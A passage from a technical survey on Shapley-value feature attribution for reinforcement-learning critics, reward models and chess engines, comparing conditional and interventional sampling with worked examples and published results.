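Chess is a more favourable case for removing features, because many altered boards still have a sensible value. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides a chess engine's evaluation among the pieces. The engine, Stockfish 17.1, receives the same position with some pieces missing. Both kings always stay, and so does other information such as whose turn it is. Spinnato converts the engine's score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's probability of winning:

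p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

An advantage of one pawn gives a probability of about 59%. A board with only the two kings is a draw, so v(∅) is 0.5.

Removing pieces can create an illegal position, for example one in which the side to move is already giving checkmate. The program switches the side to move and tries again. If the position is still illegal, the program assigns it 0.5 without evaluating it. Some of the values in the Shapley formula therefore come from a different position than the intended one, and others are assumed.

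Stockfish also differs from a critic because it searches. It evaluates each altered board for 0.1 seconds by calculating possible continuations under the normal rules, so it can find a checkmate that a missing pawn allows. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn receives credit for helping Black, because White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards without it. A critic that only runs a network once can't correct a bad estimate this way. Search doesn't fully remove the dependence on unusual inputs, since the engine still has to evaluate the positions where its calculation stops.

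The results often match chess knowledge. In one position, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 to its side, and a black rook trapped behind pawns contributes 0.32. But these numbers are averages over many boards, and Spinnato warns that they don't equal the effect of removing the piece from the actual position. The two can differ widely because, with 12 pieces besides the kings, the effect of removing one piece from the full board gets only one twelfth of the Shapley weight. The rest goes to boards that are also missing other pieces, and many of those boards could not arise legally from the game.

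Spinnato also compares Stockfish with another engine, Leela, on the same position and finds that they divide the credit differently between a white rook and a black queen. The engines may evaluate the position itself differently, or they may differ on boards with missing pieces, and the attributions alone don't show which.

### Crediting parts of a text

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score a complete answer. Dividing the score among the words would give the language model more detailed feedback, but the reward model then has to score incomplete answers. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for tokens (words or parts of words), phrases or sentences. To score a subset of these, it keeps their text in place and fills the other positions with empty spaces. The paper describes this as a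 practical approximation of the ideal method, in which the language model would write the missing parts and the score would be an average over many versions.

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead mask individual tokens and score them with SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the scores of the masked texts). They treat the token scores as noisy estimates and learn how much weight to give them during training.

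A distorted score for an incomplete text moves credit between the parts without changing the total. Suppose a two-sentence answer scores 4, each sentence alone scores 1, and an empty answer scores 0. Each sentence then receives ½ × 1 + ½ × (4 − 1) = 2. If the gaps in the text cause the reward model to give the first sentence alone a score of 5 instead of 1, the first sentence receives ½ × 5 + ½ × (4 − 1) = 4 and the second receives ½ × 1 + ½ × (4 − 5) = 0.

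Some evidence suggests that reward models score unusual text strangely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, including fragments of code and whitespace. Models with similar training ranked the tokens very differently, and the models tended to overvalue frequent tokens. The study did not test attribution, and a one-word answer suits its prompt better than a paragraph full of gaps suits most prompts. But the results suggest that credit calculated from fragments could depend on which reward model an engineer uses.

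Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested a different kind of attribution, which divides a reward model's score among its internal components. Nadaf compared each component's calculated contribution with the change in score after swapping its activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so the contributions did not predict the swaps' effects. The swaps are also an imperfect standard, because they can produce internal states unlike those of any ordinary text, though Nadaf's software flags such cases.

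Training results are only indirect evidence about whether the credit is right. Cao et al. and Koo et al. both prove that their methods of redistributing the reward leave the best possible policy unchanged, so a model can still learn well when credit is badly divided. Cao et al. report faster learning and higher final rewards than with a single score at the end. Koo et al. measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning. Compared with training on the single score, using SHAP alone raised this rate from 48.7% to 54.0% on one set of dialogues and lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on another.

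## How can an attribution be computed from in-distribution samples only?

An attribution can avoid unseen inputs by averaging the critic's outputs only over states that actually occur. Conditional sampling does this for Shapley values. To hide some features of a state s, it takes the states s' that the policy visits and that agree with s on the features in C, then averages the critic's values for them:

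v(C) = Σ p(s' | s_C) V(s').

Here s_C is the set of values of the kept features in s, and p(s' | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in s' when it observes those values. Each s' is a complete state that the agent can be in, so the critic is never evaluated on a car doing 100 km/h in a garage. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average has the lowest mean squared error relative to V of any prediction that uses only the kept features.

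### The two-feature example

In the example with two features that always agree, the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), with returns of 0 and 1. Every critic x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) fits them. To explain the output at (1,1), conditional sampling uses the fact that either feature reveals the other:

- v(∅) = ½ f(0,0) + ½ f(1,1) = 0.5
- v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 1

Both Shapley values are therefore ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25 for any c, whereas interventional sampling gave 2 and −1.5 for c = 3. When c = 0, the critic's formula ignores x₂, but x₂ still receives 0.25. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which inputs the formula uses.

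Projecting a gradient onto the direction in which the data varies restricts it in a similar way. That direction is u = (1,1)/√2, and the gradient at (1,1) is (1 + c, −c). The slope along u is (1 + c − c)/√2 = 1/√2, so the projected gradient is u/√2 = (0.5, 0.5), again for every c.

This version needs stronger assumptions than the Shapley version. A slope along the diagonal depends on points such as (0.99, 0.99), which the data doesn't contain, and the result is the same for every c only because all these critics are linear. For a real task, this version also requires finding the directions in which the data varies near each state, while the Shapley version needs only the visited states and their frequencies.

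### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek built their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), on this kind of averaging. It uses the policy's steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. SVERL explains three things separately: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. Each has its own characteristic function:

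- **Behaviour:** v(C) is the average probability that the policy chooses a given action, taken over the visited states that match s on C.
- **Outcome:** v(C) is the expected return if the agent chooses its action from the features in C whenever it is in s, and uses all features everywhere else.
- **Prediction:** v(C) is the critic's average value over the matching states, as defined above.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each action has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination adds 10, so the values of the two junctions are 8 and 9. Turning left at the first junction would reach the destination by an equally long route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map.

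Direction and distance always receive equal credit, because either is enough to identify the junction:

| Credit of each feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that sees neither feature turns left or right with equal probability, so its expected return is ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Seeing either feature raises this to 9, so each is credited with half the increase, 2.5. At the first junction, both turns are equally good, so the sign adds nothing to the return. The critic still predicts 8 there, which is 0.5 below its average of 8.5, and the two features share that difference.

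Only the prediction column explains the critic. A useful feature can receive negative credit in that column, as in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and its first guess, AA, gets a clue of one, meaning that one letter is in the right place. The clue receives positive credit for behaviour and outcome because the agent needs it to choose its next guess. It receives negative credit for the prediction because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

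The outcome column requires the returns from actions the policy doesn't take, which in-distribution samples of the critic cannot provide. For example, calculating the 4 at the second junction requires knowing what happens after a right turn. Beechey and colleagues calculated such returns from the rules of small games or estimated them by playing episodes to the end.

### When the state is familiar but the action is not

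The definition above evaluates a state-value critic only at visited states, but an action-value critic must also be evaluated only at actions the policy takes in those states. Beechey and colleagues (2023) average Q(s', a) over the matching states s' while keeping the action a fixed, although the policy may never take a in some of those states.

The road signs example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we want to explain the Q-value of turning right at the first junction, which is 8. With both features hidden, the average also includes the Q-value of turning right at the second junction, which the policy never does. If the critic assigns q to that state-action pair, then v(∅) = (8 + q)/2, and each feature's Shapley value is (8 − q)/4. The true q is −1, which makes each Shapley value 2.25. If the critic wrongly assigns 8, each Shapley value is 0, and if it assigns 12, each is −1.

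One solution is to treat the action as a feature that is always kept, and average only over recorded pairs that contain it. The baseline is then the critic's average value over the occasions when the agent took that action. In the recorded pairs, the agent turns right only at the first junction, so both features receive an attribution of zero for that action.

When a critic is trained offline, the learned policy might visit states that the dataset lacks. Sampling from that policy's steady-state distribution would then mean evaluating the critic outside its training data. To use only values that the data supports, an attribution has to draw its samples from the dataset.

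### Approximating the averages with networks

Exact calculation takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a four-by-four game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as the limit of what is feasible. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which trains networks to approximate the results. For a critic it works as follows:

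1. Run the policy and store the states it visits.
2. Train a network, the characteristic model, to estimate v(C). Each training example is a stored state s with a random set C. The program replaces the features outside C with a marker value that never occurs in the data, and the network learns to predict V(s) from the rest.
3. Train another network, the Shapley model, to output a number φ̂ᵢ for each feature of s. For random s and C, the program adjusts it to shrink (v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ)², where the sum runs over the features in C. Very small and very large sets come up most often.
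4. Correct the total by adding (1/n) × [V(s) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ] to every feature's number, where the sum runs over all n features.

Step 2 works because many states look identical once some features are hidden. The network receives the same input for all of them, so its squared error is smallest when it outputs their average value, which is v(C). The marker resembles the black patch used in masking, but here the critic evaluates only complete stored states. The inputs with markers go to a different network, which was trained on such inputs.

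In the two-feature example, either feature alone raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so the loss in step 3 is smallest when both numbers are 0.5. They add up to 1, but the total should be 0.5, so step 4 subtracts 0.25 from each, which gives the correct answer of 0.25.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact Shapley values for every state the policy visits, if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit. They tested its accuracy on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact answers. When explaining outcomes, which requires an extra network, each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so a Shapley model trained on approximate values of v(C) was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

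In a simple grid world, the number of training updates needed to explain behaviour grew roughly as a power of the number of states, while adding features had little effect when the number of states was fixed. The largest Mastermind game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. An exact calculation would involve about 69 billion sets of features for each state, but the two networks converged after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates. Nobody could check those explanations against exact values. The Shapley model's low loss shows only that it matched the characteristic model, which could itself be wrong.

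A faster variant omits the characteristic model. Each time v(C) is needed, the program draws one matching state and uses the output for that state. These single-sample estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. On the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. It requires a way to draw a matching state, which is easy when there are only 53 states to choose from.

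Explanations also have to stay accurate while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks for a critic's predictions alongside the agent. With one or two updates to these networks for each policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent's performance improved quickly, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. In a separate test on behaviour, they trained on old data from the agent's buffer and gave more weight to actions that the current policy favours. This reduced the error, but training on fresh data from the current policy was still more accurate.

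### Visited states are not enough

An attribution method that starts from visited states can still leave the training distribution, because it may alter those states. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines v(C) for a policy by the same conditional average as SVERL. Its algorithm runs SHAP on each state the agent visited, but doesn't specify how to draw the missing features conditionally. Beechey and colleagues point out that the standard SHAP software fills in missing features as if they were independent. If ReShap uses that software in the standard way, its attributions are interventional even though its formula is conditional.

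In LunarLander, one of its test tasks, the features include the lander's altitude and whether each leg touches the ground. Filling them in independently can produce a lander high above the surface with both legs on the ground. For the Atari games in the study, the features are 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen, so it is hard even to recognise an impossible combination.

ReShap also trains simple models to imitate the agent. In the game RoadRunner, decision trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the returns of the two agents they imitated. These returns are not evidence for the attributions, because the trees train on recorded states and actions and don't use the Shapley values. Agreement on the agent's own states was also a poor guide to an imitation's return in LunarLander, where a decision tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while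 a logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned 198.4%.

### Drawing a default action from experience

Credit for actions needs a similar restriction. When actions are continuous, COMA's baseline can only average over a sample of them, and the critic may know little about actions sampled at random. Huang proposes SAFE, which compares the agent's action with one it took at some other time:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, āᵢ)).

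The default action āᵢ is drawn uniformly at random from agent i's experience buffer, while the state and the teammates' actions stay fixed. As the policy settles, its usual actions make up more of the buffer. Huang argues that the critic's values for these default actions are therefore sufficiently trained and that the credit is accurate.

Huang tested SAFE on a simulated highway where a group of cars drives close together towards oncoming vehicles. Each experiment had three runs. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision for SAFE, COMA and QMIX (a method that combines a separate value for each agent into a team value):

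| Cars / oncoming vehicles | SAFE | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.859 |
| 3 / 2 | 0.067 | 0.759 | 0.993 |
| 5 / 2 | 0.082 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| 7 / 2 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.423 |

Much of the gap could come from the controls. SAFE's cars could steer at any angle up to 45 degrees, while the others had five commands, such as changing lane or slowing down. Huang therefore also compared SAFE with four variants that had continuous steering, using three cars and two oncoming vehicles. One variant fixed the default action at zero, another used the mean of 32 actions from the buffer, and a third was a continuous version of COMA. SAFE did clearly better than all four.

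These results measure how well the cars drove, not how accurate the credit was. The argument that the credit is accurate has a gap, because an action can be common in the buffer but never have been seen in the current state with the teammates' current actions. SAFE samples the action independently of both the state and the teammates' actions, so it is a form of interventional sampling.

The two-feature example applies if x₁ is the situation and x₂ is the action. Suppose an agent always swerves when there is an obstacle, (1,1), and never swerves otherwise, (0,0). Each action makes up half the buffer. When there is an obstacle, SAFE draws "don't swerve" half the time, and the critic's value for that unseen pair is 1 + c. The average baseline is ½ (1 + c) + ½ × 1 = 1 + c/2. Swerving has a value of 1, so its average credit is −c/2. This credit is −1.5 for c = 3 and +0.5 for c = −1, although both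 critics fit the data perfectly.

Exploration reduces the problem in practice. Huang's cars began with completely random steering, and the random share fell to 5% over 50,000 episodes, so they tried many actions in many situations. But their teammates were also steering randomly early on, so the critic's training data may include few cases where one car acts unusually while the rest of a trained team coordinates well.

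Huang also proves that SAFE's baseline doesn't bias the policy's training. But the proof requires only that the baseline not depend on the agent's own action. It would hold even if the baseline's value were badly wrong, so it is no evidence that the credit is accurate.

In another experiment, a single default action worked better than averaging the critic over 30 to 100 of them. Huang says this is because more samples add bias. That explanation is doubtful, because averaging over more draws from the same buffer leaves the expected baseline unchanged and reduces its noise. With three runs, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

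An in-distribution version of SAFE would draw the default action only from moments with a similar state and similar actions by teammates. In the swerving example, such moments contain only swerves, so the data has no other action to compare with and the credit would be zero.

### Ways of finding matching states

All these methods need samples that match s on the kept features. The simplest source is the experience buffer. If several stored states match s on these features, the program can average the critic's values for them, using only real states as inputs.

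Matches become rare as more features are kept. If a buffer holds a million states with ten independent features, each with ten equally likely values, about 1,000 stored states match s on three given features, about one matches on six, and there is only a 1% chance of a match on eight. If the only match is s itself, v(C) equals V(s) and the hidden features seem to contribute nothing. For any one feature, sets that contain at least seven of the other nine make up 30% of the Shapley weight, so the lack of other matches would distort the result considerably. Real features are usually correlated, which makes matches more common, but continuous features almost never match exactly.

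The program can instead accept the nearest stored states. This gives the critic only real inputs, but those states differ from s on the features that are supposed to stay fixed. Accepting only closer matches leaves fewer samples and makes the average noisier. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* identifies this sparse coverage as a main obstacle to using FastSVERL with continuous states.

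*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents the distribution of the missing features, given the kept ones, with a kernel mean embedding. This is a summary from which averages can be calculated directly, without drawing individual samples. The paper also bounds how much the Shapley values can change when the state is perturbed, but a stable attribution can still be wrong if the data contains little about the kept combination of features.

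A learned generative model can produce new matching states when the buffer has none. Beechey and colleagues mention variational inference as one way to approximate the conditional distribution, and Beechey and Şimşek suggest that a learned model could generalise across thinly covered regions. But the generative model, like the critic, has to extrapolate where data is scarce, and it may produce states that the critic has never seen.

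Statistical methods make stronger assumptions about the data in exchange for a guarantee. The restricted shuffling that Borgonovo and colleagues use replaces one feature at a time:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by matching ranks, so that its median becomes 0, for example.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others and calculate the residuals, which are the parts the prediction misses.
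3. Shuffle the residuals among the records and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the result back to the feature's original scale.

They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the old ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning their joint distribution is normal after step 1. Their other method replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them. It has a similar guarantee under the same assumption.

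In simulated data that met the assumption, both methods gave importance scores close to the true ones for linear models and neural networks, but the scores for random forests varied more. On the Boston Housing data, however, the two methods' scores for land zoned for large plots differed by a factor of 75. In theory, the methods should agree when the assumption holds and the model predicts accurately, so at least one was probably still producing unrealistic houses.

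Many control tasks violate this assumption. For example, when a robot circles a pillar, knowing one of its x and y coordinates doesn't change the average of the other. The residuals are then the coordinates themselves, so shuffling them can put the robot inside the pillar.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

If the environment is a simulator, a researcher can change its internal state and render the new screen, so the image is always consistent with the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 11 papers that used such maps to make 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

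Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations based on saliency maps of agents trained to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and the maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting changed in strength, and it didn't reappear symmetrically when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence of a general strategy.

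In Amidar, the maps strongly highlighted the displayed score. The researchers held the score constant, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

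The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with how strongly the map highlighted it. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but not establish them. Their edits to the game state are a better test than blurring pixels because the game can produce the edited screens. A researcher can also continue the game from the edited state and see what happens, which is impossible with a blurred picture.

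However, a state can be valid in the game without being one the critic was trained on. An agent that always opens its tunnel on the right may never have seen one on the left, and no normal game of Amidar starts with a score of 3,000. The network must extrapolate to evaluate such states. The overestimates that Witty and colleagues found in Amidar were for states of this kind. To use edited states for an in-distribution attribution, a researcher would have to compare them with the training data and discard any that have no close match.

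## What can an attribution restricted to in-distribution samples no longer tell us?

Restricting an attribution to in-distribution samples protects it from the critic's errors at unseen inputs. But the restricted attribution cannot separate features that always occur together or assign credit to an action the agent never takes. It can also credit a feature that the critic ignores. Researchers disagree about whether the protection is worth these limitations. For a critic, that depends on how people use its values.

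### Features that always occur together

In the two-feature example, where every critic x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) fits the data, conditional sampling gives each feature an attribution of 0.25 at (1,1) for any c. We therefore can't tell from these attributions whether the critic uses x₁, x₂ or both.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, calculate the size of such families of models. If n features depend on only d underlying quantities, the data satisfies n − d constraints. Each constraint equals zero on the data, so adding it to any of the model's n inputs changes the formula but not the predictions there. The family therefore has n(n − d) dimensions. For a robot arm described by 10 numbers that all follow from 4 joint angles, the family has 10 × 6 = 60 dimensions. Conditional sampling gives the same explanation for every model in the family.

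Conditional sampling can hide which feature a critic responds to. If the coin and the end wall in CoinRun are always visible together, it gives them equal credit, although Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's critic responded to the wall and hardly at all to the coin.

### Credit for a feature the critic ignores

With c = 0, the critic's output is x₁, but x₂ still receives credit because x₁ can be inferred from it. That credit is x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 0.25 at (1,1) and −0.25 at (0,0). A nonzero conditional Shapley value therefore doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example to argue against conditional sampling.

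It would be natural to blame the missing inputs, since nothing in this data shows that x₂ is irrelevant. But the credit remains when the data does show it. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the two agree in a share q of all inputs. At (1,1), knowing only x₂ makes the average output q, so

φ₂ = ½ (q − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = (q − 0.5)/2,

and x₁ receives the rest of the total of 0.5.

| Share of inputs where the features agree | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
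|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The critic is the same in every row. In the 90% row, the features differ in one input in ten, and the critic has correctly learned from those inputs to ignore x₂. Conditional sampling still gives x₂ two fifths of the credit.

### Actions without alternatives

In the column of five squares, the agent always moves down. Moving up from s2 would lower its expected return by 0.171, but an attribution that uses only recorded pairs can't calculate this difference. The only baseline left is the value of moving down, so moving down gets a credit of zero. The credit for moving up is undefined because no recorded pair includes that move.

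A credit of zero can therefore mean either that the alternatives were equally good or that the data contained none. COMA also gives zero under a deterministic policy, because its baseline puts no weight on other actions. But COMA's user can switch to another baseline, such as a fixed default action, and use the critic to estimate its value. Restricting the attribution to recorded pairs rules that out.

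The problem grows during training, since most policies become less random. Suppose the agent visits a state 100 times. If it takes an alternative action 10% of the time, the data will almost certainly contain an example. At 1% the chance of an example is 63%, and at 0.1% it is 10%. Older transitions in the experience buffer can fill some gaps, though they may date from when the agent's teammates behaved differently.

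Features can become correlated in the same way during training. Suppose a car at first drives both fast and slowly in all weathers, but later always drives fast when it is dry and slowly when it rains. If x₁ is dry weather and x₂ is high speed, training moves the car from the first row of the table to the last. A critic that depends only on the weather would seem to start depending on speed, although its formula hadn't changed. When we compare attributions from different stages of training, we can therefore mistake a change in the agent's behavior for a change in the critic.

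### The dispute over missing features

Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure the effect of one input, they set it to a value and leave the others as they were, which is an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense. Observing that x₁ = 1 is different, because it also changes what we should expect of x₂. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers given to the program, which can take any combination of values even if the true features can't. The absent inputs should therefore be drawn from their ordinary distribution, regardless of the values of the kept ones. This is called interventional sampling.

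They also point out that SHAP's theory called for conditional averages, while its software used interventional ones as an easier approximation. In their view, the approximation was right and the theory was wrong, so estimating the conditional averages more accurately makes the method worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had proposed such an improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, arguing that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Frye and colleagues object that interventional sampling runs a model outside its training distribution, and they call the result garbage in, garbage out.

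One of their experiments has a known correct answer. Each data point has 20 features, all noisy copies of a hidden number, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features copy the opposite number, which makes the point an outlier. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Interventional explanations failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional method combined features from points with different hidden numbers, which created new outliers.

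The two camps disagree most clearly about a feature that the model doesn't use directly. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional credit for sex fell to zero, but its conditional credit hardly changed. Frye and colleagues see this as a strength of conditional credit, because they consider a model that infers sex from other features to be as biased as one that uses it directly. Janzing and colleagues consider credit for an unused input to be an error.

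Numerical comparisons have not resolved this, partly because each side measures accuracy against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested both methods on linear models and found that interventional values were closer to the truth. They defined the true attribution as each feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value. Aas and colleagues also report more accurate approximations, but they were approximating the conditional values.

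*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional values, which describe the model, and conditional values, which describe the data, depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives an example of each. A loan applicant wants to know which inputs directly raise the chance of approval, so interventional values fit. A researcher studying gene expression in blood cancer wants to know about the biology, and conditional values identified more of the relevant variables. The paper also proposes a decomposition that uses both.

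*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accepts that interventional sampling explains the algorithm, but proposes another option that also counts the effects features have on each other in the world. This method credits each feature with its total effect, divided into a direct part and a part that acts through other features. Doing so requires knowing which features cause which.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the debate as still ongoing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that interventional and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and ask researchers to report theirs.

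### Who is right about a critic?

Ignoring impossible inputs is easiest to justify for a classifier that only ever receives real data. A critic is different because training a policy against it pushes the policy towards inputs with high values. In the swerving example, where x₁ is the obstacle and x₂ the swerve, the critic's value at an obstacle is 1 + c for not swerving and 1 for swerving. A policy trained to maximise the critic will therefore stop swerving if c = 3 and keep swerving if c = −1.

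Conditional sampling gives the same credit in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the danger. Interventional sampling does, because it gives swerving a negative credit when c = 3. Janzing and colleagues are right if the goal is to learn where a critic will push a policy, but the negative credit doesn't show whether swerving is a good idea.

Aas, Frye and their colleagues are right to exclude combinations of features that no action can produce. A policy can stop swerving, but it can't put a lander high above the surface with both legs on the ground. Since the policy can't reach that state however highly the critic values it, there is little reason to let that value influence an explanation. A sensible compromise might be to replace actions freely but fill in state features conditionally. This follows from the argument above but still needs an experimental test.

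Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional Shapley values describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its conditional Shapley value in a single model trained on all ten. For an exact critic, v(C) is likewise the expected return given the features in C, so the attribution describes how informative each feature is about the return under the current policy.

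### Value functions that try to satisfy both sides

Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the density of the data:

v(C) = f(x_C, x′) × p(x_C, x′).

Here the features in C keep their observed values, the rest come from a baseline x′, and p is the density of the combined input. An impossible combination has zero density, so the critic's value there has no effect. In the two-feature example with baseline (0,0), v is 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature receives 0.25 for any c.

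They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which include robustness to changes in the model where data is rare. To test this robustness, they gave an income model a bias based on sex, then changed its outputs on inputs away from the data. The changed model agreed with the original on over 99% of test cases. The attribution to sex turned negative under interventional sampling and fell by more than half under two conditional methods, but changed only slightly under their value function.

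However, the method explains the model's output multiplied by the input's probability (f × p) instead of the output f alone. Suppose a critic always predicts 10 and has one feature, which is 1 in 80% of the data and 0 in the rest. With 0 as the baseline, changing the feature to 1 raises f × p from 10 × 0.2 = 2 to 10 × 0.8 = 8. The method credits the feature with 6, although the feature has no influence on the critic. On images, removing the pixels that this method ranked highest reduced f × p faster than removing those ranked highest by the two rival methods. But removing the pixels chosen with a fixed baseline reduced f faster.

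In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) leave the model f unchanged. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the absent features by interventional sampling, then discards any completed input outside a chosen region Z. They prove that, among sampling schemes that don't use the model's outputs outside Z, theirs is closest to the interventional distribution.

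Everything then depends on Z. Take the critic f = x₁ with features that agree 90% of the time, so that (1,0) and (0,1) each make up 5% of the data. The attributions at (1,1) are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, Z = inputs with probability above 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, Z = inputs with probability above 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

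At the lower threshold, Z contains all four inputs, and the ignored feature correctly receives no credit. At the higher threshold, Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1), and the ignored feature receives half the credit. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature always receives zero credit if Z is a product of separate ranges, one for each feature. They acknowledge that the method loses accuracy when the data fills only a thin part of the space. If the two features always agree, ManifoldShap gives the same attributions as conditional sampling.

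In one of their tests, the model output x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. Across 500 points, interventional sampling never ranked x₂ above x₁, while ManifoldShap ranked it higher for 4% of points and conditional sampling for over 30%. They then altered the model outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional sampling ranked x₂ higher for over half of the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

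They also built a classifier that used only race for real criminal defendants and, for inputs outside Z, only two invented columns correlated with race. Interventional sampling, conditional sampling and a version of Yeh and colleagues' method all ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first.

These tests favour ManifoldShap because the researchers altered each model in the kind of region that the method excludes. They also used the original model's interventional values as the correct answer. Choosing Z would be much harder for a trained critic, because nobody knows in advance where its values start to go wrong.

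### When the conditional samples are wrong

Conditional attributions also depend on how accurate the estimated averages are. With continuous features, the only sample that matches the kept features may be the input itself, so v(C) equals the full prediction for every set C except the empty one. The first feature in each ordering then receives the whole difference between the full prediction and the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so all receive the same credit. If a critic predicts 10, its average prediction is 6 and there are four features, each receives 1, even if the critic uses only one of them.

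Training a network to estimate the averages does not necessarily help. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible fit to a finite dataset is the average over exact matches, which has the same problem. A less flexible network can interpolate between samples, but its estimates then depend on how it generalises. FastSVERL's characteristic model uses the same kind of training loss, so the result from Yeh and colleagues should apply when the model trains on a fixed set of stored states.

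A low loss does not guarantee that the attribution is accurate either. In the income experiment, Yeh and colleagues retrained the estimating network to hide the credit assigned to the sex feature. Its loss on held-out data went from 0.0278 to 0.0277, while the credit fell by more than half. They also report that one generative model used to draw conditional samples changed the values of features that should have stayed fixed.

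Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured how well networks can learn different kinds of Shapley values directly. The network's most important feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for conditional values and 80% of the time for interventional values.

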